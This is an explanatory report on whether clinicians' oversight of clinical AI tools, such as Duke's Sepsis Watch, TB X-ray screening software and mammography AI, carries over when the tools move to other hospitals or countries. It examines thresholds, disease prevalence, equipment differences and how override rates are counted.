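# Does human oversight of clinical AI still work when the AI moves to another hospital or country?

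## What human oversight of clinical AI consists of, and what it means to move it

Human oversight of clinical AI means that doctors and nurses check an artificial-intelligence system's output before it affects a patient's care. The system may mark a suspected blood clot on a scan or score a patient's risk of a severe infection, and a clinician then accepts or rejects that output. Hospitals depend on this step because the systems make mistakes. A hospital often designs the checking around its own staff and routines, which makes it harder to move than the software. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, supplies a sepsis model that runs in hundreds of US hospitals, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Checks that catch the software's errors at one site (any hospital, clinic or screening unit that uses the AI) may not catch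 them at another.

### One alert at Duke University Hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe how the system works in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Every hour a model turns each patient's history, vital signs, laboratory results and medications into a risk score between 0 and 1. A tablet shows high-risk patients as red cards and patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis as black cards. The tablet is used by a nurse on the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. When a red card appears, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor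 responsible for the patient, who confirms or dismisses the suspected sepsis. If the physician confirms it, the nurse makes sure that antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test follow within three hours, and writes a note in the record for the doctors who will admit the patient.

This is an oversight protocol, a set arrangement that specifies who reviews which outputs, when, with what information, and what they may do. It starts with an alert, meaning any AI output that prompts a clinician to look at a patient, an image or a decision. The protocol names a reviewer (here two, in sequence), requires a decision, gives someone the power to act on it, and ends with follow-up. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* gives a similar list of things an institution must specify, and warns that a checkpoint that exists in name only can leave the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

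An override is a decision to reject an AI output after seeing it, as when a physician hears the nurse's call and dismisses it. An alert that nobody opens or acts on is a non-response, although many studies count it as an override too. The override rate is the share of outputs that clinicians do not follow, and its meaning depends on which of these a study counts.

Follow-up also extends beyond the individual patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, people watch the pattern over weeks and change the tool or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. At Duke, a governance committee carried out the systemic oversight, receiving weekly figures on alert volume and treatment and approving changes. In the first version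 of the workflow, for instance, the rapid response nurse followed up on overdue treatments by phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team found that the message had to go straight to the bedside nurse, and changed the call.

### How often the alerts are right

The threshold is the score above which the AI raises an alert. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for another sepsis model across 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who were flagged, was 62%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who were not flagged, was 87.6%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was 14.5%. Patients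 without sepsis outnumbered those with it by about thirty to one, so wrongly flagging 12.4% of them produced about 3,800 false alerts, compared with about 650 true ones. PPV therefore depends on how common the disease is at a site as well as on the model.

This means that the reviewer is right to dismiss about six alerts in seven, and the skill lies in recognizing the one that is real. Frequent false alerts also cause alert fatigue, a decline in attention. An earlier warning tool at Duke had caused so much alert fatigue that the designers of Sepsis Watch sent the new alerts to rapid response nurses instead of frontline emergency staff.

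Researchers usually test whether a model works in a new setting by external validation, which means running it on patients from a place or period other than the one it learned from. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, did this with the Duke model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four departments, so the model still performed well by this measure.

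The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows the limits of that figure. With thresholds set to give a PPV of 20% everywhere, the model caught 76.2% of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27.0% at one of the standalone departments. The data were historical, so no clinician at Summa received an alert. The researchers counted the alerts that would have gone to "either a charge nurse or rapid response team", so it was still undecided who would review them. They advised a silent trial before a threshold was set. In a silent trial, the AI runs on live data but its output is hidden from the clinicians giving care. This is one form of local validation, which means testing at the site of use with that site's own patients and staff.

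### Four conditions for a meaningful check

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary that putting a clinician in the loop does not by itself amount to oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions for oversight. Reviewers must know the system, have time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able in practice to step in. Whether they meet each condition depends as much on where they work as on the reviewers themselves.

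Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians at Duke. Even there, both groups said they lacked the understanding to judge whether the model was valid, though some had learned how it tended to behave. One physician had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later, so the alert repeated a suspicion the physician already had. That knowledge is useful but specific to Duke. A reviewer who had learned the tool there would probably misread its alerts in a department where doctors order cultures more freely, or later.

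Duke protected the nurse's time by choosing a threshold that gave at most four high-risk alerts an hour, but it didn't protect the physicians' time in the same way. One nurse told interviewers of waiting an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. How much such a wait matters depends on how early the warning comes. For the newer version of Epic's sepsis model, the median lead time ranged from 1.9 to 10.2 hours, and at the short end a two-hour wait would use up all the lead time. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II's argument that rushed care leaves little room for careful review, especially in poorly funded settings. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the very large patient loads in many low- and middle-income countries.

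Who may contradict whom also varies. A Duke nurse said it would be hard to press an emergency physician to start antibiotics, because the two groups did not work together and the physicians did not know who the nurses were. The same rule might work smoothly in a small hospital where the staff know and work with each other. Clinicians in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* tied accountability for AI to clinical hierarchy, the right to prescribe and legal exposure, all of which differ between countries. Even a doctor with full authority can take on extra work and legal risk by rejecting an AI's output. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) doubt that such review can serve as a failsafe at all. They give the example of a thyroid nodule that looks benign to the doctor and malignant to the AI. A doctor who overrides the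 AI must document and justify not taking a biopsy, and faces liability if the AI was right.

Of the four, practical ability depends most on a hospital's resources. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, includes in this the technical means to adapt or switch off the system. Duke had its developers on site, and two months after launch they released a new version with functions the nurses had been handling on paper. A hospital that buys its AI may have to ask the vendor for changes and wait. It may also lack the staff, and a protocol that starts with a rapid response nurse cannot begin in a hospital that has none. In *Overcoming Barriers in the Introduction of Early Warning Scores*, ten experts described uneven organisation of emergency response within Austrian hospitals and strained staffing, though they were discussing simpler warning scores, not AI.

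### Three kinds of move

The shortest move is between sites of one network, as when Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019. The employer, governance committee and developers can stay the same in such a move, while the staff and the mix of patients change. The value of an alert may also change. Emergency physicians at the main hospital told Sandhu and colleagues that they already thought about sepsis all the time, and expected the tool to help more in community settings with fewer resources. The published evaluation by Sendak and colleagues covers only the main hospital.

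When a tool moves between health systems, as in the move from Duke to Summa that Valan and colleagues simulated with past data, it also leaves behind the people who built the arrangement. Four of the fifteen clinicians in the Duke interviews had helped to design Sepsis Watch, and clinicians had promoted it to their colleagues as a home-grown solution, which it would not be at a second health system.

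When a clinical AI moves to another country, the law changes, and often the professions do too. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, but that classification has no force abroad. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that the European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer and the hospital. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital must assign oversight to a person with the competence, training and authority to do it, so the vendor cannot supply a complete protocol.

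Geographic distance is only a rough guide to how hard it is to move oversight. Two teaching hospitals in different countries may resemble each other more than either resembles a rural clinic in its own network.

### Copying the form or preserving the function

A hospital importing a protocol can copy its form (the same job titles, screens and phone calls) or try to preserve what those things achieve. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) develops this distinction from an 18-month rollout of AI tools for outpatient triage, cancer case conferences and drug dosing at a large teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China. Drawing on 17 internal documents, the paper groups the recurring problems and their solutions into six governance functions. One is that a lasting body, rather than a temporary project team, owns the system; another is that someone with authority monitors it and controls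 updates. In Hebei, a provincial research centre and a hospital AI laboratory owned the system. The paper suggests that a governance office or steering committee could do the same job in a more decentralised health system. It calls this functional transferability, meaning that a hospital can adopt the functions without copying the organisations that perform them.

The paper is about managing AI across an institution, but the distinction applies equally to bedside review. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a sepsis programme in which alerts go to nurses, who decide for themselves whether to tell a doctor. They passed on about 55% of alerts. The designers chose nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The form differs from Duke's, but the function is much the same, since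 someone filters the alerts and the serious ones reach a person who can treat the patient. The Austrian work on warning scores likewise concludes that the exact structure of the responding team may matter less than a timely response.

A hospital that copies only the formal arrangements for oversight may not get oversight that works. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke's rapid response nurses had little contact with emergency physicians. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building those relationships, work that a workflow diagram doesn't show. The Hebei hospital suspended its cancer tool for a time because clinicians were unsure what standing its recommendations had, then put in writing that they were advisory. According to the paper, governance mostly grows out of such disputes. If so, a hospital that imports the finished rules misses the process that helped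 the original staff understand them.

Function, however, is harder to inspect than form. The Hebei study looks for it in documents, which can show that a hospital has assigned a task but not that anyone performs it well. The study acknowledges that it covers a single case and calls for comparative studies that track clinical outcomes. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) proposes the right test, which is whether the safeguard works under the conditions in which it must protect the patient.

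### The question, and what would answer it

An oversight protocol transfers if reviewers at the new site catch the AI's errors and follow its correct advice about as well as reviewers did at the original site. Two rates measure this. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, lowers the catch rate, while excessive distrust raises the false rejection rate.

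The model's accuracy does not determine either number. In an invented example, an AI gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs at each site, and rejecting an output means deciding the opposite.

| | AI outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 100 | 80 (80%) | 45 (5%) | 65 |
| New site, same accuracy, weaker oversight | 100 | 30 (30%) | 45 (5%) | 115 |
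| New site, lower accuracy, same oversight | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 (5%) | 80 |

In the second row, the model passes external validation, but patients are worse off than if nobody had reviewed its output, because the reviewers introduce more errors than they remove. In the third row, the model makes errors twice as often, but the oversight transfers perfectly and reviewers prevent most of the harm. Someone who tested only the model would approve the second-row site, even though patients fare worse there than at the third-row site.

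The most direct evidence would come from measuring both rates under the same protocol before and after a move. Because the correct answer for real patients may not be known until later, such a study could include seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among test cases to see whether reviewers catch them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly recommends validating the whole pathway, including the clinician's response, and not only the model.

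The first site would also have to keep measuring after the move, because reviewers' behavior changes over time even at the same site. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the scans that the AI had marked positive; by the second year they rejected 12%. A comparison of experienced reviewers at the old site with reviewers new to the AI at the new site could therefore show a gap of 18 percentage points that the move did not cause. Individual radiologists differed even more. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, so a change of staff could also produce a gap.

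No published study appears to have measured one oversight protocol before and after a move in this way. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of sites that differ in several ways at once, which makes it easier to show that oversight varies between them than to show why.

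## How patients, thresholds and equipment change the alerts reviewers receive

The same AI with the same settings can send far more alerts to staff at one hospital than at another, and a larger share of those alerts can be false. Reviewers who receive different alerts ought to respond differently, so anyone comparing how clinicians at two sites treat an AI's output needs to compare the alerts they received first.

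### How common the disease is

The formula for PPV shows how much depends on prevalence, the share of patients at a site who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Multiplying sensitivity by prevalence gives the share of all patients who trigger true alerts, and multiplying (1 − specificity) by (1 − prevalence) gives the share who trigger false ones. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at two sites, and each site runs it on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 10% of patients at the first site and 2% at the second.

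| | Patients with the disease | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | PPV | Share a perfect reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% | 53% |
| Second site | 20 | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% | 86% |

Reviewers who never made a mistake would have an override rate of 53% at the first site and 86% at the second. At both sites, their catch rate would be 100% and their false rejection rate would be zero. The override rate would be 33 percentage points higher at the second site even though the oversight was equally good.

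A stable override rate can also mislead. If reviewers at the second site also rejected 53% of alerts, they would reject about 60 of the 114 and therefore accept at least 38 of the 98 false ones. A manager who saw the same override rate at both sites might conclude that the protocol had transferred, even though the catch rate had dropped to 61% at most. The override rate is of little use unless correct and incorrect rejections are counted separately.

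*Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a 2020 review, found published PPVs for sepsis alerts ranging from 5.8% to 54%. The studies differed in their alert systems as well as their patients, so prevalence explains only part of the range.

How often a model triggers alerts can also depend on the stage of a patient's stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of the model's predictions in the first two hours of a hospital stay reached the alert threshold, compared with between 1.7% and 2.9% after that. With the same model and threshold, a reviewer in a department that sees patients only on arrival would get alerts much more often than a reviewer on a ward.

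The worked example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the AI moves, but they often change. Even the updated Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Fixed thresholds and local ones

Screening for tuberculosis (TB) shows most clearly what happens when a threshold chosen in one place is used in another. Software scores each chest X-ray, and the screening team asks everyone who scores above the threshold for a sputum sample. A laboratory test then confirms or rules out TB, so researchers can count the false alerts directly.

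The World Health Organization (WHO) found that the accuracy of these programs varied substantially between settings, even when the software and threshold were the same. It therefore considers calibrating the threshold for each setting and population essential. After calibration, WHO advises programmes to keep monitoring measures such as the proportion of images the software reads as abnormal.

A new site cannot rely on the score itself instead, because its meaning varies between products and versions. Training slides from the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that coordinates work against the disease, say that an X-ray scored 30 by one product is not as likely to show TB as an X-ray scored 30 by another. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on 774 people in South Africa and found that thresholds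 differed notably even between versions of the same product. A software update can therefore make a site's threshold unsuitable even when nothing else there has changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) accordingly recommends that programmes check performance again after each substantive update.

The choice of threshold greatly affects workload. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people screened in Uganda. About 5.4% scored at or above the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, which would have caught an estimated 79.1% of TB cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised that estimate to 89.9% but roughly tripled the number of people needing a sputum test, to 16.9% of those screened. Both estimates assume that one in 1,000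 people scoring below 0.1 had TB, since the team did not ask them for sputum. If the true figure was three in 1,000, the lower threshold caught only 74.5% of cases.

The Ugandan data also show why the mix of patients matters. A man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had a 2% chance of testing positive, the same as a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89. Older people more often have other abnormalities on their X-rays, and TB was about four times as common in men. At the same threshold, a clinic that mainly sees older women would therefore send many more people for tests that come back negative than a clinic for young men. However, setting separate thresholds by age and sex helped only slightly, raising sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

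*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reset its screening software's threshold during daily use in Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila. Before the site used the software, its radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have matched the radiologists' referral rate. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

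The laboratory could handle 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the site screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. After two weeks it was referring 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Nearly eight months later, with referrals at 32.6%, the team found that only 1.5% of tests were positive among people who had scored between 28 and 31. It then raised the threshold to 32, and referrals fell to 24.7%.

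The team calculated that raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 confirmed cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases (26%). These figures understate the number of missed cases, because the 340 include only people who scored 28 or more. The software referred no one who scored lower, although people with symptoms gave a sample whatever their score.

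If review starts only after an alert, nobody can correct a case that the AI wrongly scores below the threshold. The Manila staff valued having a radiologist who could disagree with a low score and refer the patient anyway, and some wanted more freedom to test people below the threshold. A site that copied the threshold without the radiologist would lose this way of referring patients with low scores.

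Emergency departments face the same choice with sepsis. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, lowering the alert threshold from a predicted probability of 5% to 3.6% raised sensitivity from 76.4% to 80.1% and increased false alerts from about 10 to 12 a day. Whether two more false alerts a day are acceptable depends on who has to answer them. The threshold is therefore as much a part of the oversight protocol as the choice of reviewer, and a hospital with fewer staff may need a different one.

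### The attempt to move TREWScore to Utrecht

Sometimes a hospital runs into problems before it can choose a threshold. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning Score, or TREWScore, predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. Its developers trained it on a database of American intensive care patients and reported in 2015 that it gave a median warning of 28 hours. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to bring it to the University Medical Center in Utrecht. The team compared 53,330 intensive care stays in a later version of the American database with 18,013 of their own.

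The first difference was in the patients. Doctors in Utrecht put 86% of patients on a ventilator, compared with 48% in the American data, which fits the Dutch practice of reserving intensive care for the most acutely ill. But sepsis was less common in Utrecht, at 14.2% of stays compared with 31.9%. Part of that gap may come from how sepsis was identified. Dutch clinicians assessed patients for it every day, while the American figure relied on administrative diagnosis codes, which can overstate how common it is.

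The score's inputs were the second obstacle. It used 54 predictors, of which 31 were readily available in Utrecht. The team had to convert the units of seven others, construct 14 from other data, and search written notes for one. They could not reproduce the remaining predictor, the time since a patient's first organ failure, because the original publication hadn't defined it clearly. Some of the available data also came too late. Utrecht's doctors had 24 hours after admission to record a patient's other illnesses, so a score calculated on arrival would have to omit them.

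Third, shock, which the score was meant to predict, was more common in Utrecht and developed later. By the same criteria, about 31% of sepsis patients there went into shock, compared with 23% in the American data, and the median time to shock was 44 hours instead of 20. Under a protocol based on the American timing, nurses might have to act on a warning much earlier than Utrecht's patients needed.

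Lower prevalence would also have changed the alerts. The published counts imply that septic shock occurred in about 4% of all stays in Utrecht and 7% to 9% of the American ones. With the sensitivity and specificity of the worked example, that difference alone would lower PPV from roughly 40% to 27%. The real effect is unknown because the team decided not to validate the score or prepare it for use. Their experience shows how much work precedes a move, but not whether the score would have been accurate in Utrecht or how Dutch clinicians would have responded to it.

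The definition of the outcome can affect a model's measured performance even when the patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's precision (PPV) and lead time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. A reviewer's rejection of an alert can therefore count as correct at one hospital and as a mistake at another that defines sepsis differently.

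### One screening programme, three machines

Equipment can change the alerts within a single organisation. For *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. Six sites had taken the mammograms in 2022 and 2023 with machines from Siemens, GE and Philips. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips, and the scores still differed after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

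They then simulated an AI that flagged every mammogram scoring above a threshold. They chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together and then for each machine separately.

| Machine | Mammograms | Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Machine's own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
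| Siemens | 11,773 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 5,136 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5,764 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, a radiologist reading Siemens images would have received almost five times as many alerts per 100 women as one reading Philips images. The published figures imply that about 8% of the Philips alerts were correct, compared with 2.4% of the Siemens alerts. But the AI missed the most cancers on the Philips machines, where it failed to flag 12 of 35. Reviewers who judged the AI by how often its alerts were correct would have trusted it most on those machines.

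Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%. The AI missed 14 of the 115 cancers that the programme had found at screening, down from 16. It detected four more on the Philips machines and two fewer on the Siemens machines. The AI still performed poorly on the Philips machines, and Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some equipment. They suspect that the AI was trained on too few images from such machines, but could not confirm this because the AI's manufacturer has not published the details.

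Even 12.7% would be a heavy load for this programme. Its radiologists meet to discuss a mammogram when either of two readers finds something suspicious, which happened for 6.3% of women. Discussing every flagged case this way would at least double the number of cases they discuss.

The study included only 35 cancers on the Philips machines, so the sensitivity of 65.7% could plausibly lie anywhere between 48% and 81%. Blum and colleagues also tested the thresholds on the same mammograms they had used to choose them, which tends to make the results look better. They warn that someone who reads images from several machines might dismiss a suspicious finding because of a low score, without knowing that low scores are normal for that machine. That is plausible, but their simulation could not test it because no radiologist saw the scores.

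### How the mix of cases changes the reviewer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a laboratory study at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, suggests that reviewers' own standards change as well as the alerts they receive. The study used mammograms from 758 women, exactly half of whom had been diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening; the Swiss programme found about five cases per 1,000 mammograms. Three radiologists, who were not told how many of the women had cancer, read the mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

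| | Cancers recalled, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

When reading without AI, the study radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original readers had, and recalled about twenty times as many healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the collection and became more inclined to suspect it. Other explanations are possible, because the study radiologists were not the original readers, they had no access to the women's symptoms or biopsy histories, and no real patient depended on their answers.

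The comparison with and without AI is cleaner because the same radiologists read the same images both times, although they always did the reading with AI second. The AI's threshold came from earlier work in ordinary screening, where it matched the average radiologist's specificity. On this collection, the AI alone would have flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women. When the radiologists used the AI, their recall rates for both groups moved closer to these figures. They missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without AI and recalled 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23.

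Most of the changes were from suspicious to normal. The more experienced reader switched 102 cases this way, 32 of which were cancers, and only four the other way. Readers deferred to the AI more often on subtle signs, such as a distortion in the breast tissue, than on calcium deposits. A threshold that a hospital brings from elsewhere may therefore change what reviewers regard as suspicious, as well as the number of alerts they receive.

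By the same reasoning, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists who read a list with few cancers to become more reluctant to recall anyone, though they did not test this. If they are right, reviewers at the second site in the worked example would also reject more of the correct alerts, so the false rejection rate would rise along with the override rate.

Most evidence from live care is about intensive care nurses and bedside monitor alarms, which are much simpler than AI. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. But *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% were false. Patients in that study had more than 900 alarms a day, so many that a nurse could fall behind even if every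 alarm were real.

It is hard to isolate the effect of false alarms on a working ward. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites earlier findings that the number of false and nuisance alarms largely determines how fast staff respond. In the study itself, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms, meaning they checked the cause and then dealt with it or told a doctor. After the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms, the share rose to 46.9%. False alarms seem to weaken the response, but local working practices can partly restore it.

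An override rate counts rejected false alerts and rejected correct alerts together, but one small study of a sepsis alert measured them separately. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* tested a simple rule on patients aged 70 and over, with a sample of 84, and had the attending physician confirm or reject each alert. This review raised specificity from 78.0% to 97.6%, so the physicians removed about nine in ten false alerts. It also cut sensitivity from 33.3% to 10.7%, so they rejected about two-thirds of the correct ones.

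## What override rates measure and why they differ between hospitals

An override rate is easier to obtain than a catch rate, because a hospital can usually calculate it from its software's logs, whereas a catch rate requires someone to establish which outputs were wrong. But override rates aren't comparable between hospitals that count different events, and even hospitals with the same rate can have very different oversight.

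### What counts as an override

An override rate can depend on whether a study counts prescriptions or individual suggestions. MedGuard, a prescribing tool from Taiwan, raises an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that no recorded diagnosis explains, and suggests diagnoses that may be missing from the record. Its developers used 1.3 billion prescriptions to work out which diagnoses usually accompany which drugs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed 44 doctors who used it at a hospital in Taichung. Alerts appeared on 10,006 prescriptions, and the doctors accepted at least one suggestion on 5,658 of them, an override rate of 43.5%. But those alerts contained 12,237 separate suggestions, of which the doctors accepted 5,681, an override rate of 53.6%. The second rate is higher because a doctor who accepts one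 of two suggestions is counted as overriding the other.

Some earlier studies of MedGuard counted an alert as accepted if the doctor acknowledged it. In one of these studies, cited by Liu and colleagues, doctors accepted 48.9% of alerts but changed the prescription after only 28.1% of those. The override rate was 51% if acknowledging an alert counts as accepting it, and 86% if accepting it requires changing the prescription.

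It is harder to tell whether a doctor rejected a warning or did not respond to it. At a large emergency department in Seoul, warnings appear as a line of text on the ordering screen, and doctors can carry on without answering them. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, counted an override whenever a doctor completed the order without making the relevant change. Two clinicians checked a sample by hand, and their judgments matched this rule 95% of the time. But the count still included both doctors who read the warning and disagreed and doctors who never noticed it. Yoo and colleagues suggest that eye trackers could separate the two groups.

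Repeated alerts can inflate the override count. At a London teaching hospital, a reminder to assess the risk of blood clots appeared for every medicine prescribed until someone filled in the assessment or pressed an override button. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) counted repeated reminders as one alert if the same prescriber saw them while dealing with one patient. A doctor who dismissed the reminder for five medicines in a row for the same patient would count as one override in their figures, but five in a log of every click.

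The override rate also depends on which alerts are counted. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, have "soft" limits that a clinician can override and "hard" limits that block the programmed dose. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) excluded hard-limit alerts and reported that clinicians overrode 96.4% of the remaining 3.83 million. Including the roughly 290,000 hard-limit alerts would lower the rate to about 90%.

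### How equal rates can hide unequal oversight

Suppose that two sites have settled all this and count in the same way. The override rate then depends on three quantities:

override rate = (share of wrong outputs × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × false rejection rate)

In an invented example, an AI gives 1,000 outputs at each of two sites, and 20% of each site's outputs are wrong. Reviewers at site A reject 80% of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and 10% of the correct ones (the false rejection rate). At site B, the rates are 40% and 20%.

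| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 800 | 80 | 160 |
| All outputs rejected | 240 | 240 |
| Override rate | 24% | 24% |
| Share of rejections that were right | 67% | 33% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 120 |

Reviewers at both sites override 24% of outputs, but those at site B catch half as many errors and reject twice as many correct outputs as those at site A. If rejecting an output means making the opposite decision, site A ends up with 120 wrong decisions and site B with 280, compared with 200 for the AI alone.

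The override rate doesn't give even a rough estimate of the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject. If 20% of outputs are wrong, reviewers could have an override rate of 24% by catching every error and rejecting 5% of correct outputs, or by catching no errors and rejecting 30% of correct outputs.

Many studies therefore ask experts to judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. The share judged appropriate roughly corresponds to the share of rejections that were right. In the example, this would show the difference between the sites. It would not give the catch rate, because that also depends on the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, and an audit of overrides leaves those out.

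### The record on medication alerts

Researchers have studied overrides longest in prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, unusual doses and drugs that interact. Most of these systems apply fixed rules rather than learning from data. A rule can give the same warning every time two drugs are prescribed together, even for a patient who has taken both safely for years. The findings therefore apply to AI only by analogy, and a doctor may have better reasons to ignore a crude rule than a well-trained model.

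*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override, and the choice of criteria may greatly affect the results. Two of the studies covered intensive care units in the second half of 2016. Assessors judged none of the drug-interaction overrides appropriate in one study and 82% in the other. Differences in the drugs involved could explain some of that gap, but the doctors' judgement seems unlikely to have differed so much.

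Override rates vary even within one type of alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and the review calls for standardised measures.

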